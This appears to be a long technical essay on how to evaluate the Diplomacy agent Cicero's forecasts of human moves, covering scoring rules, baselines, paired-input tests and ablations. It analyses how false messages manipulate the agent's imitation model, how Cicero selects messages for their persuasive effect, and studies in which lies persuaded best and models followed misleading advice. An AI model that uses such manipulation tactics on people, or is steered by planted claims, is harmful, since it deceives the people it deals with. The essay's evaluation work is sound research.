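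In the earlier example, the anchor policy gave a French attack 20% and the piKL forecast gave it 62%. If France attacks, the 62% forecast costs 0.478 and the 20% forecast costs 1.609. If France keeps its promise, they cost 0.968 and 0.223. Let $q$ be the share of players in such positions who attack. The piKL forecast has the lower expected loss when

$$0.478\,q + 0.968\,(1-q) < 1.609\,q + 0.223\,(1-q),$$

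which simplifies to

$$q > \frac{0.744}{1.131 + 0.744} \approx 0.40.$$

Raising the forecast from the anchor policy's 20% to piKL's 62% improves it only if such players attack more than about 40% of the time. Even then, the better forecast can still be poor. At a true rate of 45%, the piKL forecast has an average loss of 0.75 per turn and the anchor policy's forecast 0.85, while a forecast of 45% would have a loss of 0.69.

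Evaluators cannot tell from a single turn which forecast is better. If half of such players attack, the piKL forecast leads by 0.19 per turn on average, but on any one turn it is either 1.13 ahead or 0.74 behind. Evaluators need about 94 independent turns for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

Top-choice accuracy is the share of turns on which the player chose the action that the forecast rated most probable. Here the anchor policy's top choice is "keep promise" and piKL's is "attack", so the break-even point is an attack rate of 50%. At a true attack rate of 45%, the anchor policy scores better on top-choice accuracy but worse on log loss. Top-choice accuracy is easy to read and common in published results, but it does not measure how confident the forecast was.

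To check calibration, the evaluator collects all the turns with a forecast near 62% and counts the attacks. With 100 such turns the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 45 attacks would be good evidence that Cicero overestimates the chance of an attack.

However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing the turns when an attack is likely from the turns when it isn't. Suppose players attack on 10 turns out of 100. One forecaster gives a 10% chance of attack every time. Another gives 40% on 20 of the turns, which include eight of the attacks, and 2.5% on the other 80, which include two. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a top-choice accuracy of 90% because neither ever puts the chance of an attack above 50%. Log loss does separate them, at 0.33 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

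### Habits that all players share

The forecaster that always says 10% knows how often people attack and nothing about the person in front of it. Real predictors can get a long way like this, because players share opening moves and many units have only one sensible order. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a set of baselines, each of which gets a little more information than the last:

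| Forecast | What it can draw on | What an improvement on the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Table of usual orders | Which power it is and the date | |
| Imitation without dialogue | Board and recent orders | Reading the position helps |
| Anchor policy | Board, recent orders and dialogue | Something in the messages helps |
| piKL forecast | All of that, plus estimated scores | Weighing the player's interests helps |

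The improvement over a baseline $b$ is the average of $\log p(a_n) - \log b(a_n)$. In the example with 100 turns, it is about 0.10.

A difference in score between the second and third rows could come from the network or its training data. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a dialogue-free imitation network that they trained on games with and without messages. Its architecture differs from that of the anchor policy, which started from a language model. Retraining the anchor policy's own network with every message removed from its training examples would give a cleaner comparison.

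Deleting the messages only at test time would be a worse baseline. In the Cicero team's simulations, imitation agents learned to associate a large number of messages with friendly behaviour. Such a model would probably predict hostility when the messages were missing, making the forecasts with dialogue look better than they should.

Opening moves deserve a separate score, because Cicero treats the first turn differently and a table of usual openings may be hard to beat on that turn. When Jacob and colleagues tested how well their models predicted people's chess moves, they left out the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides.

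### New games and new players

Test games should be ones the model hasn't trained on, but they can still include players from the training games. The anchor policy has no access to a regular player's record, but its input includes players' messages, and a network could learn that a player who phrases things a certain way tends to break promises.

To rule this out, the evaluator first picks a group of players and removes all their games from the training data. Because each game has seven players, holding out even 5% of all players removes about 30% of the games, if everyone plays equally often. The best evidence for transfer would come from a different site or a slower format, where habits of play and conversation may also differ.

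The number of players also limits what a large set of forecasts can establish. Cicero's league had 240 opposing seats, and 18 of the 82 opponents filled 129 of them, according to the game counts that Brown and colleagues list. A plain average over all forecasts would mostly describe those 18 people. The evaluator should also report an average that gives each player equal weight, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole players rather than turns.

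### How well piKL and its relatives predict moves

The most detailed published results on this kind of predictor come from games without conversation. The chess and Go gains mentioned earlier are the best cases from a larger set of tests. For chess, Jacob and colleagues took three existing imitation models, called Maia, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players of similar strength, and tried adding a search with a closer or looser tie to each model. For Go, they trained a model on about 73,000 professional games up to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The table gives top-choice accuracy:

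| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Best search setting | Loosest tie to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 points or less, so the gain for the weakest chess players is barely distinguishable from noise, while the gain for the strongest is clear. That fits the idea that better players calculate more. But too much search makes the predictions worse in every row, because the model starts to predict better moves than people play. The best setting also differs between groups, so an evaluator who chose it after seeing the test scores would slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Jacob and colleagues report that search also improved log loss after a further processing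 step, so the gain in chess and Go isn't limited to the model's top choice.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL at $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted individual units' orders only as accurately as imitation did, in a test on 226 validation games. At $\lambda = 0.001$, its accuracy was about 6% better than that of search with no tie to human play. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did badly: DORA, which learned without human data, predicted 29.1% of orders, and a related agent whose training started from human play predicted 37.8%.

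The tie at $\lambda = 0.1$ is weaker evidence against the adjustment than it sounds. In the France example, a value of 0.096 raises the probability of an attack from 20% to 25%, which leaves "keep promise" as the top choice, so top-choice accuracy is the same whether that change was right or wrong. Cicero's full mixture raises the probability to 62%, which changes the top choice. The no-press results don't show whether a change of that size helps.

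*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* compared several agents' top choices, at successive points in training, with the moves in roughly 630 human games that the imitation model hadn't trained on. Agents trained with nothing to keep them close to human play became worse at predicting people as training went on, even when they had started from an imitation model. Diplodocus-High, one of the paper's own agents, kept its accuracy high because its training included a piKL-style penalty for departing from human play. The tests used only the trained networks, without the search that the agents use in games.

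Bakhtin and colleagues make a stronger claim for the related method behind Cicero's dialogue-free policy, that it models strong human play better than imitation does. They give no accuracy figure for this claim, and the tests of that policy in their supplement measure its scores against other programs.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have done more to improve the tests than to settle how predictable Diplomacy players are. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared models of how people choose moves in games they have just learned. New games are useful here because nobody has opening habits in them yet. The study reports the log probability of people's moves and how often the move was among a model's top one, three or five. When a model rates several moves equally, the study breaks the tie at random and averages over 100 samples. A model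 of a player who thinks quickly and not very far ahead generally predicted people better than a model of an expert did.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) comes closer to Diplomacy, but it scores predictions of the next board rather than of players' orders. On 504 movement turns, its models predict how the board will change when one player's orders change, with the other players' orders either hidden or supplied. Supplying the orders sharply improved the fine-tuned models' predictions, which suggests that not knowing what the others will do remains a large source of error. Even an ideal forecaster would benefit from seeing orders that could easily have gone either way, so the improvement doesn't show that the models forecast badly.

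*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scores language models on predicting each other's actions in simulated nuclear crises. On a scale of escalation, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points. Reporting the direction of errors is useful, and an evaluator could do the same for Cicero by subtracting the actual rate of attacks from the average forecast. But the opponents in these simulations were programs, so the results don't measure how predictable people are.

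As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a figure for how accurately Cicero or any newer system forecasts people's orders in Diplomacy with conversation.

### The missing figure for Cicero

Neither the Cicero paper nor its supplement reports how well the final forecasts matched what people ordered in the 40 league games. Those games could have produced up to 3,840 final forecasts for movement turns (40 games × eight game years × two movement turns a year × six opponents), minus those for players who were already out. The paper prints forecasts for one illustrated position, but a few examples can't establish accuracy.

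The nearest substitute is a count of coordinated support moves, in which one player supports another's move and the other player makes it. Brown and colleagues found 2.6 of these per game between Cicero and other players, while the human players made 3.5. They also calculated that the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation, would have produced 2.1, and that orders from Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have produced 1.6.

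The rise from 2.1 to 2.6 shows that talking helped Cicero and its partners end up with matching orders, but it doesn't establish that conversation improved Cicero's forecasts. People wrote their orders after hearing what Cicero was planning by the end of the turn. If Cicero changed its plan and told Austria, Austria's orders would fit the new plan and might not fit the old one. The comparison therefore favours the final orders even if the forecasts never improved.

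None of the paper's figures or tables compares forecasts with orders across the league, so the figure and table data that Bakhtin and colleagues released probably won't provide that comparison. The code is more useful, since another team has already run Cicero in 24 new games. A team that had the players' consent and saved the forecasts could calculate every measure described here for both the anchor policy and piKL.

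An outsider may be able to test Cicero's predictors without recruiting anyone. Brown and colleagues mention 17,000 annotated Diplomacy dialogues that other researchers collected to study lying, and the predictors could be run on those games if the board positions and orders are available. With orders but no messages, an outsider could fairly test only the dialogue-free policy and the simpler baselines. Meta could presumably produce the league figure quickly if it kept the forecasts.

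### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Cicero can change the orders it is predicting, because it talks to the players who give them. Suppose it starts the turn by giving a French attack a 62% probability, then writes to France offering help elsewhere, and France doesn't attack. The early forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right until the message changed France's mind. Expecting an attack can also help cause one, if it makes Cicero's messages colder and France attacks because of them.

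Cicero chooses some of its messages for this kind of effect. Brown and colleagues describe a procedure in which it drafts eight messages and adds each one to the conversation in turn. For each one, it recalculates the recipient's anchor policy and piKL forecast, then estimates how well its own planned orders would do if the recipient responded as predicted. When the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. Diplomacy experts preferred the surviving messages more often than the rejected ones. But the experts judged only the messages, so their ratings don't show whether recipients' orders changed as predicted.

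Saving the last forecast before the deadline solves part of the problem. That forecast already takes Cicero's messages into account, and France can't react to Cicero's orders until the next turn, so the forecast is a fair prediction of what France will do after this conversation. It doesn't show what France would have done without the conversation. The problem returns over several turns, because Cicero may correctly predict hostility that its own earlier moves provoked. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the course of a game.

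Recorded games between people avoid the problem because the predictor had no influence on them. The published chess, Go and no-press results all use such games. But these games can't show whether a model can predict the effects of its own messages, so an evaluator should report results from recorded and live games separately. If players entered their planned orders before each round of talks, as in the 24 games mentioned above, an evaluator could score Cicero's opening forecast against France's original plan and its final forecast against France's actual orders.

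Cicero's random choice among the surviving drafts allows a more direct test. For each choice, let $d$ be the forecast probability of an attack after the message Cicero sent, minus the average of that probability over all the messages it might have sent instead. Since Cicero picked at random, $d$ is unrelated to how inclined France already was to attack. The actual rate of attacks should rise by one percentage point for each point of $d$ if the predicted effects are right, and shouldn't rise at all if the messages don't have those effects.

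This would take a lot of data, because drafts for the same plan probably don't differ much. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in $d$, distinguishing the two cases would take around 400 independent choices. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, and its designers set the filter to apply about 15% of the time, which suggests roughly 800 such choices. Many would have been unrelated to an attack, and several would have gone to the same player on the same turn. Even so, the league might have been large enough for a rough answer if Meta saved the unsent drafts and their forecasts.

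## Testing whether the forecasts follow the right evidence

Friendly messages usually come with friendly plans, so a forecast can score well by following either one. To tell which one it follows, an evaluator needs cases where the message and the plan don't match, and ordinary games contain few of them. The evaluator can create them with a *paired-input test*. In this test, the evaluator freezes a position and its conversation, changes one message, runs the predictor on both versions and compares the forecasts. Nobody has to play the turn, so a few hundred pairs require only computing time.

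The change is easiest to interpret in odds. If the versions differ only by an extra message $m$, a forecaster that follows Bayes's rule satisfies

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ with } m}{\text{odds of } a \text{ without } m} = \frac{P(m \mid a, s, e)}{P(m \mid \text{not } a, s, e)}.$$

The evaluator measures the left side. The right side is how many times more likely the message is when the player will do $a$ than when the player won't. A ratio of 1 means the message made no difference, while a ratio of 10 means the predictor treated it as strong evidence.

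The evaluator should first run the unchanged version several times. piKL draws its short list and its 256 rounds at random, so its forecasts vary a little even when the input stays the same.

### Choosing the pairs

A useful pair changes the evidence of a plan and keeps whatever usually accompanies it, or the other way round:

| Keep the same | Change | What a forecast that follows the plan should do |
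|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for agreeing to support me" | Whether the earlier conversation contains the agreement | Move much more when it does |
| The wording of a promise | Whether the speaker would gain by breaking it | Move less when the speaker would |
| A friendly tone | Whether the fleet is leaving or staying | Follow the stated move |
| The stated move | Whether the tone is friendly or hostile | Move less than it does when the stated move changes |
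| The content | The wording | Hardly move |

The second row takes four runs because the board has to change as well as the promise. France would gain from attacking on one board, but an extra German army makes the attack pointless on the other. The evaluator runs each board with and without France's promise to stay away, then checks whether the promise changes the predicted odds of an attack less on the first board. The evaluator should also compare a pair of runs that differ only in the number of messages, since volume alone can sway imitation agents.

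### The agreement England never made

Bakhtin and colleagues give a pair of predictions in their supplement. The agent plays England, and a model trained purely by imitation puts the probability that England will convoy an army to Norway, a natural follow-up to its opening, at about 94%. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the same model now puts the probability of a convoy to Belgium at 85%.

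Belgium can have had at most about 6% beforehand, so the message multiplied its odds by at least

$$\frac{0.85/0.15}{0.06/0.94} \approx 89.$$

Some increase would be reasonable if a person were playing England, because people can be persuaded. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people's attempts to persuade each other succeeded 21.1% of the time in their 24 games. At that rate, Russia's message would raise the probability from 6% to about 26%, still far below 85%.

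Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the model reverses cause and effect, as in the earlier Paris example. An agreement leads England to convoy to Belgium and also leads Russia to say thank you, so a thank-you message is not good evidence of the convoy when Russia sends it without an agreement.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose England agrees to the Belgian convoy in 30% of such positions. After an agreement, England goes to Belgium 90% of the time and Russia sends thanks 20% of the time. Without one, England goes to Belgium 5% of the time and Russia sends thanks 0.1% of the time. Almost 99% of the thank-you messages then follow a real agreement, and England goes to Belgium on 89% of the turns that contain one. A model that learns this pattern is right about the recorded games. But if Russia starts thanking England on every turn, and the thanks itself has no influence,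 England will go to Belgium on only 30.5% of turns, and on only 5% of those without an agreement.

The model also receives the earlier conversation, which shows that nobody agreed to anything. But it would rarely have needed to use that conversation during training, because the thanks alone was nearly always enough for a correct forecast.

The causal explanation is still a hypothesis, as Bakhtin and colleagues say. The model might instead favour any move that the latest message mentions. More pairs would separate these explanations. If "Please convoy to Belgium" or even "Don't convoy to Belgium" moves the forecast as much as the false thanks does, the model is probably copying the move from the message. If only the thanks has a large effect, the causal explanation is more plausible. Inserting an explicit refusal by England just before the thanks would also help.

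*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses a more general form of the problem. It shows that sequence models that choose actions by predicting what comes next can mistake their own actions for evidence about their task. This happens only when a hidden factor influences both the actions and the observations in the training data. The remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, so that it learns from their effects and not from the fact that it took them. That requires a causal model of the situation. The Belgian example isn't an exact match, because the misleading message comes from Russia, but Cicero's own messages can cause the same problem.

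### What planning corrects

Cicero's value function doesn't receive the dialogue, so Russia's thanks can't directly change its estimate of the value of a convoy to Belgium. If the convoy is a bad move, planning should count against it regardless of how the message is worded. According to the caption of the Belgian example, Cicero's planning "eliminates this weakness".

That is plausible for Cicero's own orders. When Cicero chooses them, the anchor policy counts only through the small $0.003 \log \tau$ term. If the false thanks moves the anchor policy to 85% for Belgium and 15% for Norway, Belgium gets a bonus of

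$$0.003 \log \frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 0.005.$$

Cicero will still go to Norway if it estimates that Norway is worth at least half a percentage point more of the game's score. If the difference is smaller, Russia's message can determine whether Cicero goes, but Cicero estimates that the mistake loses very little of the score.

The correction is much weaker for forecasts of other players, because most of the six values of $\lambda$ that Cicero uses for them are larger than 0.003. Suppose a message moves the anchor policy for another player in the same way, from 94% Norway to 85% Belgium, and suppose Norway would give that player 0.03 more of the score. With the value estimates held fixed and the damping term left out, as in the earlier France example, the forecasts are:

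| | Norway before the message | Norway after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | 94% | 15% |
| piKL forecast | 98% | 58% |

Planning cuts the drop from 79 percentage points to 40, but a claim about an agreement that never existed still has a large effect on the forecast.

The formula also shows that piKL itself doesn't give a promise less weight when the speaker has a motive to lie. For a single $\lambda$ and fixed value estimates, it multiplies the anchor policy's odds by a factor that depends only on the player's gain, so the promise changes the odds by the same ratio whether the gain is large or zero. A tempted player's promise can count for less only if the anchor policy has learned this from human games or if averaging over the six values of $\lambda$ has that effect. The four-run test from the table of pairs would show how much less it counts.

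Planning will reinforce a forecast based on a false claim if the claimed move suits the player, because planning checks whether the move is attractive, not whether anyone agreed to it.

One example chosen by the designers can't show that the weakness is gone. A proper test would take a few hundred positions from held-out games and insert false claims about moves that are good, bad and neutral for the player concerned. It would separately report the changes in the anchor policy, the piKL forecast and Cicero's orders. Elsewhere, the supplement says more cautiously that scoring messages through planning "partially mitigates" the difficulty of distinguishing language that causes an outcome from language that merely accompanies it, and the arithmetic above supports that wording.

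### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues come closer to a test of Cicero's forecasts with an example in the main paper. Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. Cicero has just proposed a truce, which would leave England free to concentrate on Russia and Cicero on Italy. The position stays the same while England's reply changes:

| England's reply | Cicero's forecast | Cicero's plan |
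|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | 85% that England withdraws to the North Sea | Withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies off the coast |
| Refuses, because Cicero has been fighting it all game | About 90% that England attacks | Attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees to leave if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Not reported | Withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

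The first two replies show that messages can change the plan a great deal, but not which part of the message matters, because the cooperative reply is also the friendly one. A forecast that followed tone alone could produce the same results. Evaluators could settle this by adding a hostile reply in which England agrees to leave ("I don't trust you an inch, but I'm going") and a warm one in which it refuses.

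The third reply illustrates a separate safeguard. Cicero rejects the demand because emptying Kiel and Holland would leave it too vulnerable, which it can work out from the board without concluding that England is lying. It would presumably reject the same request from an honest England.

### Filters that run the test during play

Cicero runs a version of the paired-input test on its own drafts. One filter calculates the probability of Cicero's intended action with and without the draft message in the conversation. If adding the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the draft, because the message probably contradicts the plan.

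This filter gives rare evidence that a Cicero action predictor responds to what messages mean. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it on 1,013 messages, 20 of which annotators had marked as contradicting the intended action. It caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) but also flagged 24% of the other messages. When one contradictory and one ordinary message were picked at random, the contradictory one had the larger drop about 78% of the time, which is well above chance but not precise. The researchers also set the threshold on these same messages, so the filter might do worse on new ones.

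The value-based filter described earlier scores eight drafts by how well Cicero's intended orders would do if the recipient responded as predicted. Bakhtin and colleagues could instead have trained one network to estimate the value of a message directly, but that network might have learned to reward the kinds of messages that winners write, even if those messages had no effect. In Cicero's filter, a message can score well only if it changes what the recipient is likely to do.

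The calculation accounts for the recipient's interests. If Cicero asks France to make a move that is obviously terrible for France, the anchor policy may predict that France will comply, but piKL will lower the probability that it does. The calculation doesn't let the recipient adapt to Cicero's intended action, because a real recipient won't know what that action is.

The filter's threshold of 0.007 in expected score is about 5% of an average player's score. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 127 scenarios. When experts preferred one message in a pair, it was the one the filter had accepted 62% of the time. If they had a preference in all 127 scenarios, sampling error gives a range of about 54% to 70%. The filter seems to pick better messages, but these ratings don't test its forecasts.

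The problem described in *Shaking the foundations* could also arise in the filter. Suppose one draft thanks France for agreeing to support an attack on Belgium when France has agreed to nothing. The anchor policy has learned that such thanks usually follow an agreement, so adding the draft may raise the predicted probability of support. The draft would then get a good score for an effect it may not have. If supporting the attack does France little harm, piKL won't remove much of the error. An evaluator could test this by adding false thank-yous to the drafts and checking how often they rank near the top.

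### What Cicero can and cannot tell about lies

Cicero has no lie detector during play, so any caution has to come from the anchor policy or from the sender's estimated gain. This lets Cicero respond to some kinds of deception but not others:

| Message | What can make Cicero's forecast more cautious |
|---|---|
| A promise that the sender would gain by breaking | The estimated gain, wording and recent orders |
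| The same promise from someone who will keep it | The same gain, so an honest player can look just as suspicious |
| A lie from someone with no gain that the value function can detect | Wording and recent orders |
| False friendship with no specific move | Wording and recent orders |
| A lie about what a third player is planning | Nothing directly |

Because Cicero plans with each player separately, a warning from Italy about Austria should have no direct effect on its forecast for Austria. Players often exchange information about others, so this protects Cicero from some false rumours but also prevents it from using true ones.

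Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested how much Cicero's value function can reveal about lies. They looked at proposals in which one player asks another to make a move and promises something in return, and calculated three quantities:

- *Bait* is how much the recipient gains by going along with the proposal if the sender keeps the promise.
- *Switch* is how much the recipient loses, after going along with it, if the sender breaks the promise.
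- *Edge* is how much a sender who breaks the promise gains because the recipient went along.

A classifier combined these quantities with the text of the message. On 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, it caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message, giving a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that the system could extract. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised recall only to 30%.

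The one false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word. A value function can show that a player would gain by breaking a promise, but not whether the player will break it. The classifier isn't part of Cicero, and it also uses the text, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well Cicero recognises lies.

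People also detect few lies. In the 24 games with Cicero, players marked 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people as lies, and the recipients correctly identified five of them. Players marked 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. The published rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, exaggerate the difference because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. These players knew that a program was in the game, whereas the anchor policy learned from games between people. It may therefore give too much weight to promises from people who know a program is playing. An evaluator should include pairs from games like these.

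### The same test on an end-to-end policy

An evaluator can change a message to an end-to-end policy just as easily, but can only observe what the policy does. Take the single network that might attack Anna's garrison. The attack gains $G$ if the garrison leaves and loses $L$ if it stays. An agent that uses a forecast should attack when the probability $p$ that the garrison leaves satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

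Suppose Anna adds, "I'm moving out, and I never liked working with you anyway," and the network attacks when it would otherwise have held back. The message may have changed a belief, raising something like $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, with the threshold for attacking at 0.5. Or it may have changed a preference, leaving $p$ at 0.4 but reducing the weight on keeping peace with Anna, which lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Either change would produce the same attack. The network may also have learned to attack after messages like this without having any internal quantity that corresponds to $p$.

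An unchanged action is also hard to interpret, because a message could raise $p$ from 0.55 to 0.95 and the network would attack both times. With the forecasting program, the evaluator could read both values directly. The network's action probabilities can reveal smaller shifts, but they are probabilities of its own move, not Anna's. Unless the evaluator can read a belief from the network's activations, the test can show that the message mattered but not why.

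The Belgian example has the same limitation. The 94% and 85% are probabilities for moves by England, the agent's own country. They show that Russia's message can manipulate the imitation model, but not whether the model now represents an agreement, predicts different moves by Russia or just repeats the requested move.

A language-model agent that follows bad advice may seem unable to recognise it, even when it can. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gave six models tasks such as choosing a safe code change or avoiding an online scam. Another model advised them, instructed either to help or to mislead them. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, every model on average rated the misleading advice below zero and the helpful advice above it. The models could often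 tell that the advice was bad and followed it anyway. The ratings came from a modified version of the experiment, so they may not match what guided the original choices, and they concern the value of the advice rather than the adviser's plans.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* offers Critical State Analysis, a practical way to run paired tests on language-model players. It replays a single phase of a game between 30 and 120 times under changed conditions, using about one-eightieth as many tokens as playing whole games. In one experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over with a particular kind of appeal. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. The researchers measured success by whether the other players changed their label for Turkey from "Enemy" to something friendlier. This measure doesn't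 distinguish a player that now expects Turkey not to attack from one that has become more willing to help Turkey.

Testing an agent through replays also takes more computation than testing a predictor. Cicero's forecast is already a probability, but an evaluator who sees only a language-model agent's orders has to replay the position to estimate how often the agent chooses each one. If an agent attacks half the time, the standard error of that estimate is 11 percentage points after 20 replays and still 4.6 after 120. The evaluator needs that many replays for each version of every pair.

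## Testing whether the agent acts on its forecasts

A program can accurately forecast Anna's retreat from the right evidence and still advance for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to attack small garrisons. To test whether the forecast affects the program's move, an evaluator can remove the forecast, replace it with another, or trace it through the logs to the final order.

### Removing, replacing and tracing a forecast

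The simplest check is to remove the forecast, but a planner like Cicero's can't run without one, so evaluators need to substitute another. If the substitute comes from a model that ignores messages, the drop in score measures what the messages added to the forecast, not the value of forecasting as a whole.

Replacement gives a sharper answer. Take the French promise again, where Cicero forecasts an attack with probability 62%. Suppose Cicero can guard the border, for an expected score of 0.14 whatever France does, or advance elsewhere, for 0.18 if France keeps its promise and 0.10 if it attacks. Advancing is better when

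$$0.18(1-p) + 0.10\,p > 0.14,$$

which means when the probability $p$ of an attack is below 50%. Cicero also slightly favours actions that fit its conversations. If the anchor policy considers advancing four times as likely as guarding, the bonus is $0.003 \log 4$, or about 0.004, and the break-even point rises to 55%.

The evaluator now overwrites the 62% forecast with a series of values from 0 to 100% and records the agent's order each time. An agent that uses the forecast as designed will switch from advancing to guarding near 55%, while an agent that ignores it will never switch. The evaluator should also report in how many turns the order switched. Overwriting the forecast before Cicero chooses its intent would show whether its messages change too.

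Tracing needs only logs. Let $x^*$ be the order that the agent submitted. The evaluator calculates how much expected score it gave up by the standard of its own forecast:

$$R = \max_x \sum_a p(a)\,u(x,a) - \sum_a p(a)\,u(x^*,a).$$

The evaluator then repeats the calculation with forecasts from similar positions. If the orders fit those forecasts just as well, the agent probably isn't using its own. A better fit with its own forecasts is weaker evidence that it does use them, because a message may have changed the forecast and the order separately. The example with England's three replies has this limitation, since Cicero's forecast and plan changed together and nobody changed one while holding the other fixed.

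Cicero's code calculates its order from the forecasts, so the forecasts can affect the order. It is unknown how often a different forecast would have led to a different order. Nobody seems to have published a replacement test that would answer this, but Cicero's designers did run removal tests.

### Removing parts of Cicero in simulated games

Brown and colleagues entered one altered agent in games against either six regular Ciceros or six *imitation agents*, which choose their orders and the topics of their messages by imitating people, without planning. They ran 280 games for each matchup, 40 with the altered agent playing each power. With seven players, an equal share of the score is 14.3%.

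| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | |
| Cicero, more talkative | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
| Cicero, more talkative, without intents | 52.0% ± 1.9 | |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% ± 1.2 | |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring dialogue | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
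| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8% ± 1.5 | 8.2% ± 0.8 |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, more talkative | 23.6% ± 1.6 | 4.8% ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, silent | 1.1% ± 0.3 | |

The comparison between the two silent Ciceros is the most relevant to whether the agent uses its forecasts. One reads the messages it receives, and the other plans from a model that never sees them. The one that reads messages scored 2.9 percentage points higher. That is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, assuming the reported errors are standard errors, as they appear to be, and it is suggestive but not strong evidence.

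Even a larger difference wouldn't isolate the effect of the forecasts, because making Cicero ignore dialogue also changes its own anchor policy and uses a network with a different architecture. The gap between Cicero and the imitation agent, 32.0% against 14.3%, is much clearer, but it reflects everything that planning adds, including better judgement of positions. Cicero lost about six points when its value function came from human games alone.

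Removing the intents didn't lower the score. It rose by 3.5 points, but that is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and the run without intents also had no message filtering. Switching off just the nonsense filters produced almost the same rise, so the missing filters may explain all of it.

### Why the talkative agents won

Filters reduce the number of messages that Cicero sends. In games against imitation agents, Brown and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between a variant's score and the number of messages it sent. Shortening the waiting times in the talkative version made Cicero send about four times as many messages and raised its score by 18 points. The same change raised the imitation agent's score by 9 points, although that agent does no planning.

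The imitation agents learned from human games that long friendly exchanges usually go with friendly orders. They act on this prediction by treating anyone who writes to them often as an ally, almost regardless of the messages' content. The false thank-you that led England to move its army to Belgium exploited the same weakness, but here the weakness decides whole games.

Six Ciceros are much harder to persuade in this way. Talking more against them added 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Their planning also relies on the value function, which doesn't take the messages as input.

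On their own, the games against imitation agents could mislead an evaluator into concluding that intents are useless and that Cicero should simply talk more. Neither conclusion carries over to people, who may stop cooperating with a player whose messages make no sense. The games against six Ciceros have a different bias. Each Cicero predicts its opponents with the same networks they use, so its forecasts may fit them unusually well.

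An ablation should use at least two populations that learned in different ways. The variants should also send the same number of messages, so that the evaluator can tell whether a change affected the content of the agent's messages or only their number.

### The same messages with the content removed

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the effect of message content more directly in 180 games among Ciceros. In each game, three randomly chosen players could send messages and the other four were silent. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, only messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the program sent random messages from earlier Diplomacy games, matched to the sender, recipient and year but unlikely to make sense in the current position.

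The researchers then estimated how the type of communication affected a player's final number of supply centres, allowing for the power it played. Messages about game actions added an estimated 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added an estimated 2.8 centres. No type of communication had a significantly different effect from random messages.

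These results are consistent with Cicero getting most of its strength from tactics, though the interval includes an effect of nearly one supply centre. They also concern how Ciceros respond to one another. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university article about the research, says that limiting communication barely changed Cicero's score and suggests that negotiation therefore plays little part in its success. That is still a guess for games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games in which a restricted Cicero would play humans, but their paper reports no results from those games.

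### Orders before and after a conversation

The count of coordinated support moves in the league games provides some evidence with people. Brown and colleagues also counted all supports for other players' units. The averages per game were:

| Orders | Supports for other players' units | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after dialogue | 6.875 | 2.600 |
| Cicero, before dialogue | 5.775 | 2.075 |
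| Diplodocus-High, which ignores dialogue | 7.375 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 3.514 |

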